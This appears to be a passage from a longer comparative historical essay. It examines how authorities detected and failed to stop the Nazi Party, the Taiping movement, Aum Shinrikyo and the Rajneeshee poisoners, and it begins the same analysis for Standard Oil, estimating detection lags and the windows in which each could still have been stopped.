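Meanwhile the authorities tried smaller measures. Bavaria banned party uniforms on 5 June 1930 and Prussia on 11 June, but Prussia had to rely on a police clause in a 1794 legal code, and its ban did not last long. From March 1931 Brüning's government issued a series of emergency decrees. Organisers had to give the police 48 hours' notice of outdoor meetings and submit posters for inspection, and late in the year a national decree banned the Nazis' brown shirts in public. In his recollections, *Arnold Brecht on Heinrich Brüning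 and the National Socialists* (1967), Brecht, a senior civil servant, agreed with the chancellor that economic and foreign policy mattered more against the Nazis than police action. The decrees may have slowed the party's growth a little, but by the end of 1931 it had more than 800,000 members, about eight times as many as in 1929.

A ban on the party, or on its stormtroopers, the SA, came up repeatedly in 1931. In February Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, thought it unnecessary. In the spring his state secretary believed that a mutiny in the Berlin SA had begun to break up the party, and advised against intervening. By September Severing no longer thought the party weak, but he feared that his police could not enforce a ban. He had some grounds for this fear, since in five Berlin police establishments with some 3,600 men, the Nazis had won between 15 and 30% of the vote in the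 1930 election.

In December Severing told the chancellor's office that he would arrest Hitler to prevent a press conference for foreign journalists. An official had suggested treating the press conference as an unauthorised political meeting, an offence that carried up to three months in prison. Brüning's staff talked Severing out of the arrest.

Groener, who had become interior minister as well as army minister, changed his mind in the spring of 1932. Police searches on 17 March found that SA units had been preparing for an alert around the first round of the presidential election, and the larger states pressed him to act. On 13 April, three days after Hindenburg's re-election, the government banned the SA and the smaller SS throughout Germany. The police met no serious resistance, but news of the plan had leaked and the stormtroopers had prepared for it. Schulz calls the result a "Schlag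 ins Wasser" (a flop). Eleven days after the ban, the Nazis won 36% in the Prussian state election.

The ban lasted only about two months, so nobody can tell what a longer one would have done. Schulz argues that it could only have been a first step. The cabinet was already considering rules to keep Nazis out of the civil service, especially the post office and customs, where they had become numerous. But Hindenburg dismissed Brüning at the end of May. His successor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban and called new elections to win Nazi support. By August the SA had about 445,000 men, more than four times as many as the Versailles treaty allowed the German army.

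### Eighteen months to absolute power

Hitler needed more than thirteen years to get from his first party meeting to the chancellorship. He then took eighteen months to remove everyone who could dismiss or outvote him.

| Date | Step | Days in office |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1933 | Reichstag Fire Decree suspends civil liberties | 29 |
| 23 March 1933 | Enabling Act lets the cabinet make laws without parliament | 52 |
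| 14 July 1933 | The Nazis become the only legal party | 165 |
| 30 June 1934 | Hitler has the SA's leaders killed | 516 |
| 2 August 1934 | Hitler combines the offices of president and chancellor | 549 |

Hitler's first cabinet included only two other Nazis, Hermann Göring and Frick, who was now national interior minister. Papen, the vice-chancellor, and the other conservatives believed they could control him. After an arsonist burned down the parliament building on 27 February, Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to sign a decree that allowed the Nazis to arrest opponents without due process and the national government to take over the states. In much of the country, SA and SS men became auxiliary police.

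The Nazis won just under 44% of the vote in the election of 5 March 1933 and needed their conservative partners for a majority. The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority because it let the cabinet override the constitution. The Nazis got the votes by arresting some deputies, threatening others and making promises to the rest, with SS men posted in the chamber.

Hitler took over a working state, whereas the Bolsheviks had needed a three-year civil war to secure power. His predecessors had also already shown how to use its emergency powers. Since 1930 Brüning had governed largely by presidential decree under Article 48 of the constitution, which gave the president those powers. On 20 July 1932 Papen used the same article to depose the government of Prussia, which controlled the largest police force in Germany. The fire decree allowed Hitler's government to take over the other states in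 the same way.

The army remained a rival for longer than the political parties did. In June 1934 the generals threatened Hitler with a coup unless he restrained the SA, whose commander wanted control of the army. Hitler had about 100 people murdered, including SA leaders and some conservatives. When President Hindenburg died five weeks later, every soldier had to swear personal loyalty to Hitler. His consolidation of power was then complete, because no president could dismiss him any longer and the army did not want to remove him.

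### Four dates for the point of no return

The election of September 1930 is the earliest plausible date for when opponents could no longer stop the party. Schulz treats it as a turning point because officials had until then thought they could contain the party by ordinary means, and afterwards its size made it a different kind of problem. This date assumes that the opponents were the police and the courts, and that they could no longer have enforced a ban on a party with six million voters. But the state carried out a ban on the SA smoothly nineteen months later, which counts against this date. A ban on the whole party would have been harder to enforce, but the state could clearly still close down a large Nazi organisation.

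July 1932 is a better date if the opponents were the democratic parties. On the 20th they lost the Prussian government and its police, and on the 31st the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats in parliament, which ruled out a democratic majority. From then on the democratic parties had to hope that Hindenburg would keep Hitler out of power.

President Hindenburg at first refused to make Hitler chancellor, offering him the vice-chancellorship instead on 13 August 1932. In November the Nazi vote fell, and the economy was beginning to recover. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says that Hitler's rise "was not inevitable" and explains the timing of his appointment by the choices of a small group around the president. On this view, opponents could have stopped Hitler until he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. This counts Hindenburg as an opponent, although he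 and his advisers wanted an authoritarian government themselves and hoped to use Hitler's following to get one.

Tetlock and Lebow's warning about imagined alternatives applies especially to this date, because it is easy to imagine Hindenburg refusing Hitler. But Hindenburg did have the power to refuse him, and had done so five months earlier. It is harder to say what would have happened next, since Hindenburg could have prevented Hitler's dictatorship that winter without saving democracy.

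Treating March 1933 as the last chance to stop Hitler assumes that parliament could still have done so by rejecting the Enabling Act. Parliament had the legal power to reject it, but Hitler already controlled the police, held emergency powers, and had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted no. Until the summer of 1934, the generals had better means of stopping him than the deputies did, but they did not try to use them.

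| Point of no return | Opponent and means | Time since the first signal | Time left after the SA ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 1930 | Police and courts banning the party | 10 years 7 months | None |
| 31 July 1932 | Democratic parties governing Prussia or forming a majority | 12 years 5 months | 3½ months |
| 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg refusing to appoint Hitler | 12 years 11 months | 9½ months |
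| 23 March 1933 | Parliament refusing him new powers | 13 years 1 month | 11 months |

Of the four dates, January 1933 is the most convincing end of the opposition window for Germany's rulers as a whole, and July 1932 is the most convincing for the republic's defenders. The two dates are only about six months apart, and with either one the window lasted more than twelve years.

Opponents used much of that time badly, partly because they had to recognise the same threat twice. Prussia recognised it in 1922, and Kahr dissolved the party on the day the police fired on its members. After Hitler promised to obey the law, governments allowed the party to return and lifted their restrictions one by one. By August 1930, officials had again assembled a case against it. The national government then took more than nineteen months to ban the SA, while Hitler's support at the polls doubled.

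## Hong Xiuquan and the Taiping movement in China, 1843–1864

In 1837 Hong Xiuquan, a villager from Guangdong in southern China, failed the imperial civil service examination for the third time, fell ill, and dreamed of meeting an old man in heaven. In 1843, after failing for the fourth and last time, he studied some Protestant tracts that he had owned for years. He concluded that the old man was God, that Jesus was his own elder brother, and that he had to rid the world of demons. He came to count China's Manchu rulers, the Qing dynasty, among these demons. In 1853 his followers, the Taipings, captured Nanjing and made it their capital. Unlike Lenin and Hitler, Hong never consolidated the power he had seized.

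| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1843 | Hong converts |
| 1844 | His follower Feng Yunshan founds the God Worshipping Society in Guangxi province |
| December 1847 | A local notable seizes Feng and denounces him |
| 11 January 1851 | Hong declares open revolt at the village of Jintian |
| 25 September 1851 | The rebels take Yong'an, their first walled town |
| 5 April 1852 | They break out of the siege of Yong'an |
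| 19 March 1853 | They break into Nanjing |
| September 1856 | The leaders begin killing one another |
| May 1862 | Government forces besiege Nanjing |
| 19 July 1864 | Nanjing falls |

### From 2,000 followers to an army

Feng did most of the early work. He settled in a mountain district of Guangxi and preached to poor Hakka, a Chinese people who had arrived late in the region and often rented land from families who had settled there earlier. By the time Hong rejoined him in August 1847, Feng had more than 2,000 followers, according to Kikuchi Hideaki's *広西における上帝会の発展と金田団営*, a study of the society's growth based on Qing archives and fieldwork.

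Later figures are rougher. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history, puts the gathering at Jintian in January 1851 at more than 10,000, and other estimates go up to 30,000. A common figure for the Taiping army in 1852 is 500,000, which presumably includes many people who never fought.

| Period | Followers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1843 to August 1847 | 3 to 2,000 | About 5 months |
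| August 1847 to January 1851 | 2,000 to 10,000–30,000 | 10–17 months |
| January 1851 to end of 1852 | 10,000–30,000 to 500,000 | 4–6 months |

The first row means little, because any group that starts with three people and survives will seem to have grown fast. The second row is the most useful, because it covers the years when officials knew about the society but it had not yet declared war on them. During that period the society roughly doubled in size each year, as the Nazi Party did between 1929 and 1933.

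### How fast a religion usually grows

The sociologist Rodney Stark worked out how fast early Christianity must have grown. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* sets out, he started from a guess of 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and an estimate of about 6 million in 300, a tenth of the Roman Empire. That is a 6,000-fold increase in 26 decades. The growth factor for one decade is therefore the 26th root of 6,000, which is 1.40, or growth of 40% a decade. The doubling time follows:

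**doubling time = 10 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.40 = 20.6 years**

Explaining this growth doesn't require miracles or mass conversions. In Ehrman Blog's *the rate of christian growth*, the historian Bart Ehrman points out that every ten Christians together had to convert only four more people per decade. He gives Stark's exact rate as 43%, about the Mormon church's growth rate, but 43% would have produced nearly 11 million Christians by 300, so 40% fits the totals better. The starting number matters more. In Ehrman Blog's *playing with the numbers of christians*, he argues for about 20 believers soon after Jesus's death, which requires growth of 56% per decade, doubling every 15.6 years.

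Peter Turchin's blog explains that growth is exponential at first because believers convert others, and more believers means more chances for an outsider to meet one. Growth later slows because each believer has only so many friends and relatives. Growing from 1% to 50% of a population takes 5.6 doublings, or about 116 years at Stark's rate. Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* reproduces Stark's table, in which Christians become a majority of the Roman Empire only around 350.

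If 20,000 people gathered at Jintian, the God Worshippers had grown tenfold in less than three and a half years. At the rate Stark estimated for early Christianity, that growth would have taken 68 years. Whole families, clans and villages joined together, and many people wanted protection as well as salvation. Hakka who had lost local feuds over land and debts joined as refugees in 1850, and some river pirates followed.

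Once the society took up arms, it could also grow by force. Li Xiucheng, later one of the Taipings' best generals, came from a village on their line of march. He recalled that the soldiers took all the food, including what people had hidden in the hills, so the villagers had to go with them. Believers burned their own houses when they left, which made it hard for them to change their minds. Captured towns added harvests, treasuries and more recruits. Stark's curve no longer applies at this stage because this growth didn't depend on people persuading their neighbours.

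Opponents can also eliminate an army much faster than a religion. Government troops trapped another branch of the God Worshippers, led by Ling Shiba, in Guangdong and destroyed it in July 1852. Roman generals could not have destroyed Christianity in one campaign, because it had no army to surround.

### The complaint of 1847

In October 1847 Hong and Feng began wrecking temples, starting with that of a popular local god. Kikuchi (2013), in *The Intolerant Ideology of the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom*, treats this as the start of the society's turn towards armed revolt. The attacks also made enemies, including Wang Zuoxin, who held a low examination degree and whose family had led the building of another temple the society wrecked. Wang seized Feng in December and, after society members freed him, caught him again in February. Wang told the county magistrate that Feng was using a book of sorcery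 to trample on the gods and followed the Old Testament instead of Qing law.

Wang's complaint is the best choice for the first signal, since it reported the danger to an official who could jail people. The magistrate suspected Wang of making it up. He questioned Feng and found no evidence of sedition, while Wang ignored a summons to testify. In May 1848 Feng took his own case to the prefect. He quoted the Chinese classics in defence of worshipping one God and pointed out that notices in Guangdong now permitted Christianity. The prefecture sent him home as a vagrant. By the summer of 1849 he and Hong were back in Guangxi.

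The magistrate may have been right about Feng. In Kikuchi's account, the society became political while Feng was in custody, Hong was away trying to free him, and the remaining members were frightened and quarrelling. In April 1848 a charcoal burner named Yang Xiuqing went into a trance, spoke as God the Father, and declared Hong the true ruler of all nations. That autumn Yang's neighbour Xiao Chaogui began speaking as Jesus, who announced in December that Hong had a mandate to lead armies against the demons. Feng's arrest therefore removed the society's organiser long enough for two leaders who were more militant to emerge, and the authorities then released him.

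From early 1850 the leaders prepared for war in secret. In April, when Hong tried on a robe in yellow, the emperor's colour, Xiao, speaking as Jesus, told him to let no outsider see it. Kikuchi notes that many plots against the Qing leaked and failed, but that these plotters stayed united. The leaders also benefited from other rebellions. Bandit armies had attacked dozens of counties in the region since May 1849 and took two county towns in August 1850. "Jesus" advised waiting until the bandits and the government had worn each other out.

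Some local officials did try to suppress the movement. In July 1850 a magistrate in Guangdong ordered Ling's branch to disband and jailed Ling's brother, but the militia he sent afterwards could not defeat the branch. On 4 December the magistrate of the county where Hong was hiding sent militia against the believers there, and the militia lost again. On 27 December 3,000 God Worshippers beat regular soldiers, and two weeks later Hong declared his revolt.

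The government had recognized the threat by 4 December 1850, so the detection lag was about three years. The lag was arguably longer, because in November 1851, ten months into the war, the imperial commissioner Saishang'a reported that prisoners still disagreed about whether the rebel king was Hong or one of his lieutenants.

### The siege of Yong'an

The government's best chance to destroy the Taipings by force came at Yong'an, which Kikuchi's *永安州時代の太平天国をめぐる一考察* describes in detail. The rebels had already escaped an encirclement around Jintian, partly because of low morale and quarrels among the government's generals. On 25 September 1851 they captured Yong'an, after burning a huge pile of firecrackers to blind the defenders on the wall with smoke.

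General Wulantai attacked three days later with about 3,000 men. The Taipings had not finished their defences, and part of their army was still on the way. Wulantai reported killing 400 or 500 of them, but he had too few men and no cannon to surround the town, so he withdrew. In mid-October, two generals who were supposed to lead the main assault reported sick, and their soldiers retreated without fighting. Yao Ying, an official at the front, then concluded that the Taipings were capable soldiers and that the government could no longer treat them as petty bandits.

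The government eventually gathered more than 40,000 troops. Wulantai nominally commanded five or six thousand of them but actually had 2,700, and malaria had left only five or six men in ten fit to fight. The Taipings had plenty of rice because they had arrived in time for the harvest, but they ran short of salt and gunpowder. Heavy guns reached the besiegers on 28 January 1852 and badly frightened people in the town.

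By then the two leading generals could hardly work together. Wulantai wanted to close the ring, and his rival Xiang Rong wanted to leave a gap and lure the rebels into the open. The eastern side was still weakly held on the night of 5 April, when the Taipings broke through it during a storm. Wulantai chased them against Xiang's advice and ran into an ambush that killed four generals and more than 1,000 men.

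The same caution and rivalry helped the rebels at Quanzhou, which they besieged from 24 May to 3 June. Its prefect, who had little more than 1,000 men, complained that the relief commanders had ten thousand each and did nothing. Soon after the town fell, Feng died of a wound in battle at a nearby river crossing. He had founded the society, and killing him in 1848 might have mattered a great deal, but the army now went on without him and in March 1853 blew a hole in the walls of Nanjing.

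### What stopping it would have cost

Stopping the movement required more resources at every stage. The resources listed in the first three rows below are rough guesses, because nobody stopped the movement at those stages.

| Time | What the government could have tried | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1848 | Keep Feng in jail and break up a society of about 2,000 | Police work and a few dozen prisoners |
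| Autumn 1850 | Attack the congregations before they joined up | Several thousand troops and perhaps a few thousand lives |
| Winter 1851–52 | Close the ring around Yong'an | 40,000 troops for half a year and perhaps tens of thousands of lives |
| 1853–64 | Fight the war that followed | 20–30 million lives by common estimates, and up to 70 million by the highest |

The first option looks like an easy way to stop the movement, but only in hindsight. The magistrate would have had to punish a man he had questioned and thought harmless, on the word of an accuser who would not appear. If officials had treated every odd sect that way, they would have jailed many harmless believers and perhaps provoked some to revolt. Jailing Feng alone might not have been enough, because Yang and Xiao rose within the movement while he was in custody.

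The government could more realistically have stopped the movement in autumn 1850. Magistrates were already attacking single congregations, and the main force had not yet gathered at Jintian, but the government's soldiers were busy with the bandit armies. At Yong'an the government finally had enough troops, but it lacked a commander who could make them act together. Saishang'a had authority to execute officers who disobeyed him, but he had never led an army.

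### After Nanjing

Magistrates with jails and village militia lost their chance to stop the movement in December 1850, three years after Wang's complaint. A regular army could still have contained the revolt in Guangxi until the breakout of 5 April 1852. The opposition window, counted from the complaint, was therefore four years and four months. Subtracting the detection lag leaves 16 months. The army took nearly 14 of those to bring heavy guns to Yong'an, which left about ten weeks for a siege with them.

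Neither date was final for the dynasty as a whole, because it later found other ways to fight the Taiping. Its old ones failed soon after Nanjing fell. *糧臺紛爭與咸同戰時財政* (Liu Zenghe, 2015) reports that military costs rose as never before, and that the provincial funds the central treasury normally assigned to the armies had run out. The emperor told his commanders to negotiate with the provinces for their own soldiers' pay. Zeng Guofan, an official from Hunan, raised an army in his home province, and forces like his eventually won the war, with British and French help in its later stages.

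The Taipings ruled a territory with nearly 30 million people at its peak. In September 1856 Hong turned on Yang, who could give him orders in God's name while in a trance. A rival leader, Wei Changhui, killed Yang and his followers, and Hong then had Wei executed. Shi Dakai, another of the best commanders, left with his troops.

Liu Chen (2017), in *从密议、密函到明诏*, argues that the movement declined gradually and that its defeat should not be dated from these killings. He holds that the strategic balance shifted only between 1860 and 1862, and he gives much weight to infighting among local commanders. The later course of the war supports him to some extent. Government forces retook important cities on the Yangtze in 1856 and 1858, but they could not begin the final siege of Nanjing until May 1862. A regime fatally weakened in 1856 would probably not have lasted another eight years.

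On either dating, the Taipings held a capital for more than eleven years without completing consolidation. Their opponents could still win after the seizure, as the Whites could in Russia in 1919, and unlike the Whites, they did. But they had to retake the country town by town. The historian J. K. Fairbank, quoted in oook.info's *J. K. Fairbank on Taiping*, counted some 600 walled cities that changed hands during the war, often with massacres. Hong died inside Nanjing on 1 June 1864, seven weeks before the city fell.

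## Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, 1984–1995

In February 1984 Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, started a yoga group in Tokyo. The group became a religion called Aum Shinrikyo, and eleven years after it began, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. Asahara wanted to rule Japan but never came close. Unlike Lenin and Hitler, who had said openly that they meant to replace the government, Aum armed itself in secret while it had the legal protection of a registered religion.

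| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1989 | Tokyo's government recognises Aum as a religious corporation |
| November 1989 | Members murder the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife and their baby son |
| February 1990 | Asahara and 24 followers stand for parliament and all lose |
| October 1990 | Police search Aum's premises over a land purchase |
| 27 June 1994 | A sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto kills eight people |
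| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory finds traces of sarin near Aum's main compound |
| 20 March 1995 | The subway attack kills 14 people, the last of whom dies in 2020 |
| 22 March 1995 | Police raid Aum's premises |
| 16 May 1995 | Police arrest Asahara |

Asahara first tried to win power legally. He received about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes in his district, fewer than he had followers. That April, he called on his inner circle to arm, according to Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. He blamed the state for his setbacks and decided that Aum had to overthrow it, according to a review by Japan's police.

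### Members and money

| Date | Members | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About 20 | Unknown |
| 1989 | About 4,000 | Under 430 million yen ($4.3 million) |
| 1992 | 10,000, by Aum's own count | Unknown |
| March 1995 | 11,400 in Japan | Over 100 billion yen ($1 billion) |

The 1989 membership figure comes from Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and the last figure comes from the intelligence agency. The rest come from *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Aum also claimed tens of thousands of followers abroad.

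Aum's membership doubled about every eight months until 1989, but did not even triple between then and March 1995. If the asset figures are roughly right, its wealth doubled every eight or nine months between its legal recognition and the subway attack, so an official who counted only members would have underestimated its growth. Membership was also a poor guide to the danger because so few members committed the crimes. Bleek notes that about a dozen people in the inner circle carried them out, while many who worked in the weapons facilities probably did not know what they were helping to make.

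### Six signals in different hands

In September 1993, when Sakamoto had been missing for almost four years, Takashi Kakimi became head of criminal affairs at the National Police Agency, which coordinates Japan's prefectural forces. He told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then regard Aum as dangerous.

Families of recruits were already complaining to the police in 1989 about kidnappings and assaults. Those complaints were early evidence, but families accuse many strict sects of holding their relatives, so the Sakamoto case is a better first signal. Sakamoto, a lawyer for people who were fighting Aum, disappeared with his wife and baby, and somebody had left an Aum badge in their home. A follower later gave the police a tip, but they did not find the bodies until after the subway attack.

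In June 1993 a failed attempt by Aum at a biological attack produced foul fumes at its building in Tokyo's Koto ward, and about 100 people complained. Police took samples, but Bleek reports that nobody tested them until after March 1995.

Aum aimed the Matsumoto attack at three judges who were due to rule on a land dispute involving the group. All three fell ill, and the court postponed its ruling. But the Nagano police suspected a local resident, a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home. They thought he had released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller, although the Senate subcommittee's staff point out that nothing in his house could have had that effect.

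Other officers in the same force traced purchases of suspicious chemicals to an Aum front company within a month of the attack, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). According to Kakimi's book *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* (2025), as reviewed by Nippon.com, the National Police Agency learned of the purchases and of the judge's connection with Aum in early August. Around the same time, the police in Kanagawa, who were investigating Sakamoto's disappearance, found that an Aum newsletter had mentioned sarin before the Matsumoto attack. Kakimi says this was when his agency realised how dangerous Aum was.

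Another clue had come on 9 July, when a strong smell spread from Aum's compound in Yamanashi prefecture, near Mount Fuji. Police went there but left when Aum refused to let them in. The national agency did not hear about a complaint of fumes and dead plants near the compound until the end of September, when the Kanagawa police told it. It ordered soil tests on 7 October.

| Signal | Who had it | When officials connected it to the rest | Delay |
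|---|---|---|---|
| Families' complaints, 1989 | Local police | August 1994 | About 5 years |
| Sakamoto's disappearance, November 1989 | Kanagawa police | August 1994 | 4 years 9 months |
| Fumes in Tokyo, June 1993 | Police in Tokyo | After the subway attack | At least 20 months |
| Lawyers' report that Asahara was preaching about sarin, April 1994 | Kanagawa police | August 1994 | About 4 months |
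| Matsumoto attack, 27 June 1994 | Nagano police | August 1994 | About 6 weeks |
| Smell at the compound, 9 July 1994 | Yamanashi police | 16 November 1994 | 130 days |

The police strongly suspected Aum in August, but they had no physical evidence of sarin at its premises until the laboratory reported on 16 November. The detection lag was five years if it includes the time spent checking that suspicion, and three months shorter if it doesn't.

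Aum's secrecy only partly explains why the authorities took so long to stop it. The group hid the murders and the weapons, but Asahara talked about sarin in his sermons, and neighbours smelled fumes from its compound. By the summer of 1994 the police had most of the evidence they needed, but it was spread across several forces.

### What slowed the police

A 1947 Japanese law, written in reaction to the wartime state's abuses, protects religious corporations from official interference. Japanese officials and experts told the Senate staff that the police could in theory investigate a religious corporation for crimes, but that this was very hard in practice. A study hosted by Japan's Cabinet Office similarly concludes that Aum's religious status undeniably weakened investigators' resolve. Even so, in October 1990, more than a year after Aum became a religious corporation, the police searched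 its premises and arrested members over a breach of land-use law.

Dividing the police into prefectural forces probably did more harm. Only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction over the known cases. The national agency wanted to use Tokyo's much larger force, but it knew of no Aum crime in Tokyo. The 1993 fumes had come from a building there, however, and if someone had tested the samples, the Tokyo police might have had their own case before the Matsumoto attack.

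The police also lacked a straightforward legal ground for a search. Kakimi's bureau drew up a search plan on 25 November 1994, nine days after the soil result, but did not base it on the sarin. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), the police intended to use the confinement of a former nurse in Yamanashi as grounds, and later that of an innkeeper in southern Japan. Kakimi says they did not have enough evidence to arrest suspects in either case. The Cabinet Office study lists six cases that could have justified a search somewhere, but describes them as a thin legal basis for searching every Aum site at once.

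A search would also have been dangerous, because officers would have been entering a suspected nerve gas plant, and they needed protective clothing from the military. On 15 December the heads of the agency discussed the plan for an hour and decided it was premature.

On 1 January 1995 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the residue on its front page. Some police officers wanted to raid Aum at once, while others wanted more evidence. Before the police acted, Asahara had his followers destroy their chemical stocks and disguise the plant as a religious building, which took until about the end of February. Later in January an earthquake devastated Kobe and kept the authorities busy.

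The police decided on 24 February to search in early March, with 3,000 investigators instead of the 600 originally planned. Four days later Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary's office manager, in Tokyo, and he died while they held him. The abduction finally gave the Tokyo police jurisdiction. On 17 March the two forces settled on 22 March for the raid, but they were still arguing about the arrangements two days later.

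### What the fear of a raid did to Aum

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed senior Aum members in prison, some of them on death row. According to a news report carried by CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published their study, they found that police pursuit of Aum was "remarkably lax", but that occasional police action badly disrupted its weapons programmes and made it shelve them several times.

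Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, gives the clearest example of police delaying Aum without knowing it. When they arrested three leaders over the land purchase in 1990, they did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders expected a big raid, so they dismantled their weapons facilities and did not start again in earnest until 1992. A routine property case had therefore delayed Aum by more than a year.

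Bleek concludes that the authorities should respond firmly to a group's smaller crimes, because this may make larger ones less likely. The 1990 arrests support him, and so does the fact that Aum became bolder after it got away with murdering Sakamoto. But the evidence is what members of one group remembered many years later, and Aum did not always retreat under pressure. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* says that Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid he expected. The police had acted in 1990 before Aum had a working weapon, but by March 1995 Aum had already used one, and months of press reports had given it time to plan.

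### Two days late

Aum never reached a point of no return in its attempt to rule Japan, but nobody could prevent the subway attack after the morning of 20 March 1995. Counting from Sakamoto's disappearance, opponents had five years and four months to prevent it. The soil result came about five years into that period, 124 days before the attack. Police raided Aum 126 days after the soil result, which was two days after the attack.

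That figure overstates how close the police came to preventing the attack. The date of the attack depended partly on the date of the raid, so an earlier raid might have provoked an earlier attack. According to Kakimi's book, six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so Aum may well have had warning of a raid.

The best time for a raid was probably between 16 November and the end of December, after the police had their evidence and before the newspaper told Aum about it. The original plan to search within two to three months would still have sent officers in by 25 February, more than three weeks before the attack. One officer on the case told Kakimi's reviewer that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the attack. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, believes it was preventable, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Kakimi now says the police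 could have searched before completing their investigations, and that he feels responsible for their indecision. His admission carries weight because he knew what evidence the police had and what a raid would have risked.

### The Oregon poisonings

A smaller religious group in the United States also hid an attack. Followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh founded a commune in Wasco County, Oregon, in 1981, and by 1984 about 7,000 people lived there. Between late August and early October 1984, some of its leaders had salad bars contaminated at ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county's main town. They hoped illness would keep local people from voting in November, so that the commune's candidates could win the county elections. The food made 751 people ill, and 45 of them went to hospital.

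Investigators knew of the victims straight away, but took about a year to recognise that someone had poisoned them on purpose, because food poisoning usually has an innocent cause, such as a cook's unwashed hands. The breakthrough came in September 1985, when the group's leader, Rajneesh, publicly accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who had led the plot and had just left the commune. The commune had collapsed by November, and Sheela pleaded guilty in 1986.

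In both cases officials saw the harm but attributed it to carelessness, by a gardener in Matsumoto and by kitchen staff in Oregon. A group that hides its part in an attack can gain months this way, even when hundreds of people know that something has happened.

### How much time secrecy bought

Japan took five years to recognise Aum as a threat, longer than any government in the earlier cases. Russia's Provisional Government took about three months with the Bolsheviks, Prussia less than three years with the Nazis, and the Qing about three years with the Taipings. Secrecy is the obvious explanation, but Aum was also small and protected by religious law, and there are too few cases to separate these causes.

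Aum could not defend itself once the police acted. Officers arrested one leader after another in April. On 16 May, eight weeks after the subway attack, they found Asahara in a hidden room at the Yamanashi compound, according to the detective who directed the arrest (Ishizawa, 2025, *30 Years After Sarin Attack Former Police Officer Recalls Arrest*). By early September the police had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 followers. Some members who were still free continued to mount attacks, but they could no longer threaten the state. They left a poison gas device in a station toilet on 5 May, and their parcel bomb maimed an aide to Tokyo's governor on the evening of Asahara's arrest.

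The police detected Aum five years late but could still stop it because it was so weak. Its assets had doubled about seven times in those five years, but it had only 11,400 members in Japan. When a rumour of another attack spread in April 1995, the authorities put more than 20,000 extra police on the streets of Tokyo in a single day. A five-year lag would be far more dangerous with a group that started out stronger or doubled its strength every few weeks.

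## Standard Oil in the United States, 1863–1911

John D. Rockefeller was a young produce merchant when he invested some of his profits in a Cleveland refinery that made kerosene for lamps. After his company came to dominate American refining, legislators, journalists and state lawyers spent thirty years trying to break his hold on the trade, and the federal government finally did. Because Rockefeller sought control of a market rather than the government, his opponents had much more time than Hitler's or Lenin's did.

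| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1863 | Rockefeller invests in a refinery |
| January 1870 | He and his partners incorporate Standard Oil in Ohio |
| February–March 1872 | Standard buys most of its Cleveland rivals |
| About 1880 | It controls about 90% of US refining |
| January 1882 | Its owners form the Standard Oil Trust |
| 2 July 1890 | The Sherman Act, a federal law against monopolies, takes effect |
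| 2 March 1892 | Ohio's supreme court declares the trust void |
| January 1899 | The owners begin to reorganise under a New Jersey company |
| November 1902 | Ida Tarbell's magazine articles on the firm begin |
| 15 November 1906 | The federal government sues |
| 15 May 1911 | The Supreme Court upholds an order to break up the firm |

### From one refinery to nine-tenths of the market

| Date | Share of US refining | Basis |
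|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 4–10% | Later estimates |
| 1879 | 90–95% of refiners, including allies | Testimony of a Standard partner |
| 1882 | 90% | The government's lawsuit of 1906 |
| 1906 | About 70% | Later estimates |
| 1911 | About 64% | Later estimates |

The partner was Henry Rogers, who told a committee of the New York legislature that nearly all the country's refiners worked in harmony with Standard. Facing hostile questioners, he had more reason to understate the figure than to inflate it. The government's claim appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), which summarises both sides' arguments. The claim is less reliable because it gives Standard 90% of oil production as well as refining, even though the firm drilled few wells of its own before the late 1880s. But the two sources roughly agree on refining. If Standard started from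 4–10% in 1870, its share of refining doubled every two to three years during that decade.

Railways helped Standard Oil grow by secretly refunding part of its freight charges in return for large, regular shipments. These rebates let it undersell smaller refiners. Many of them sold out to Standard, and the extra volume earned it better rebates. By about 1880 it also controlled the pipelines from the oil fields to the main refining cities, so a refiner who refused to sell could have trouble getting crude oil.

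Competitors could see only part of what Standard was doing. They knew what they paid for freight and guessed that Standard paid less, but they could not count the refineries it owned. The government later alleged that Standard left some of them in the names of their old owners, so that they still looked independent. In 1882 investors in forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran everything as one business. The agreement became public only in 1888, when legislators in New York and Washington investigated trusts.

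### The warning of 1872

The first warning sign was the South Improvement Company, which several railways and a few large refiners, including Rockefeller, set up in late 1871 but which never shipped any oil. They hoped to end a price war between the railways and to limit refining, since the country could refine 40,000 barrels a day and had buyers for only 16,000. The railways secretly agreed to raise their freight rates steeply and refund much of the increase to members. They would also pay members part of what everyone else paid to ship oil, so outsiders would have subsidised their competitors.

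The new rates became public on 26 February 1872. Oil producers in Pennsylvania held mass meetings and refused to sell to the members, and a committee of Congress took evidence. The railways gave in before the end of March. On 2 April, 36 days after the rates became public, Pennsylvania suspended the company's charter.

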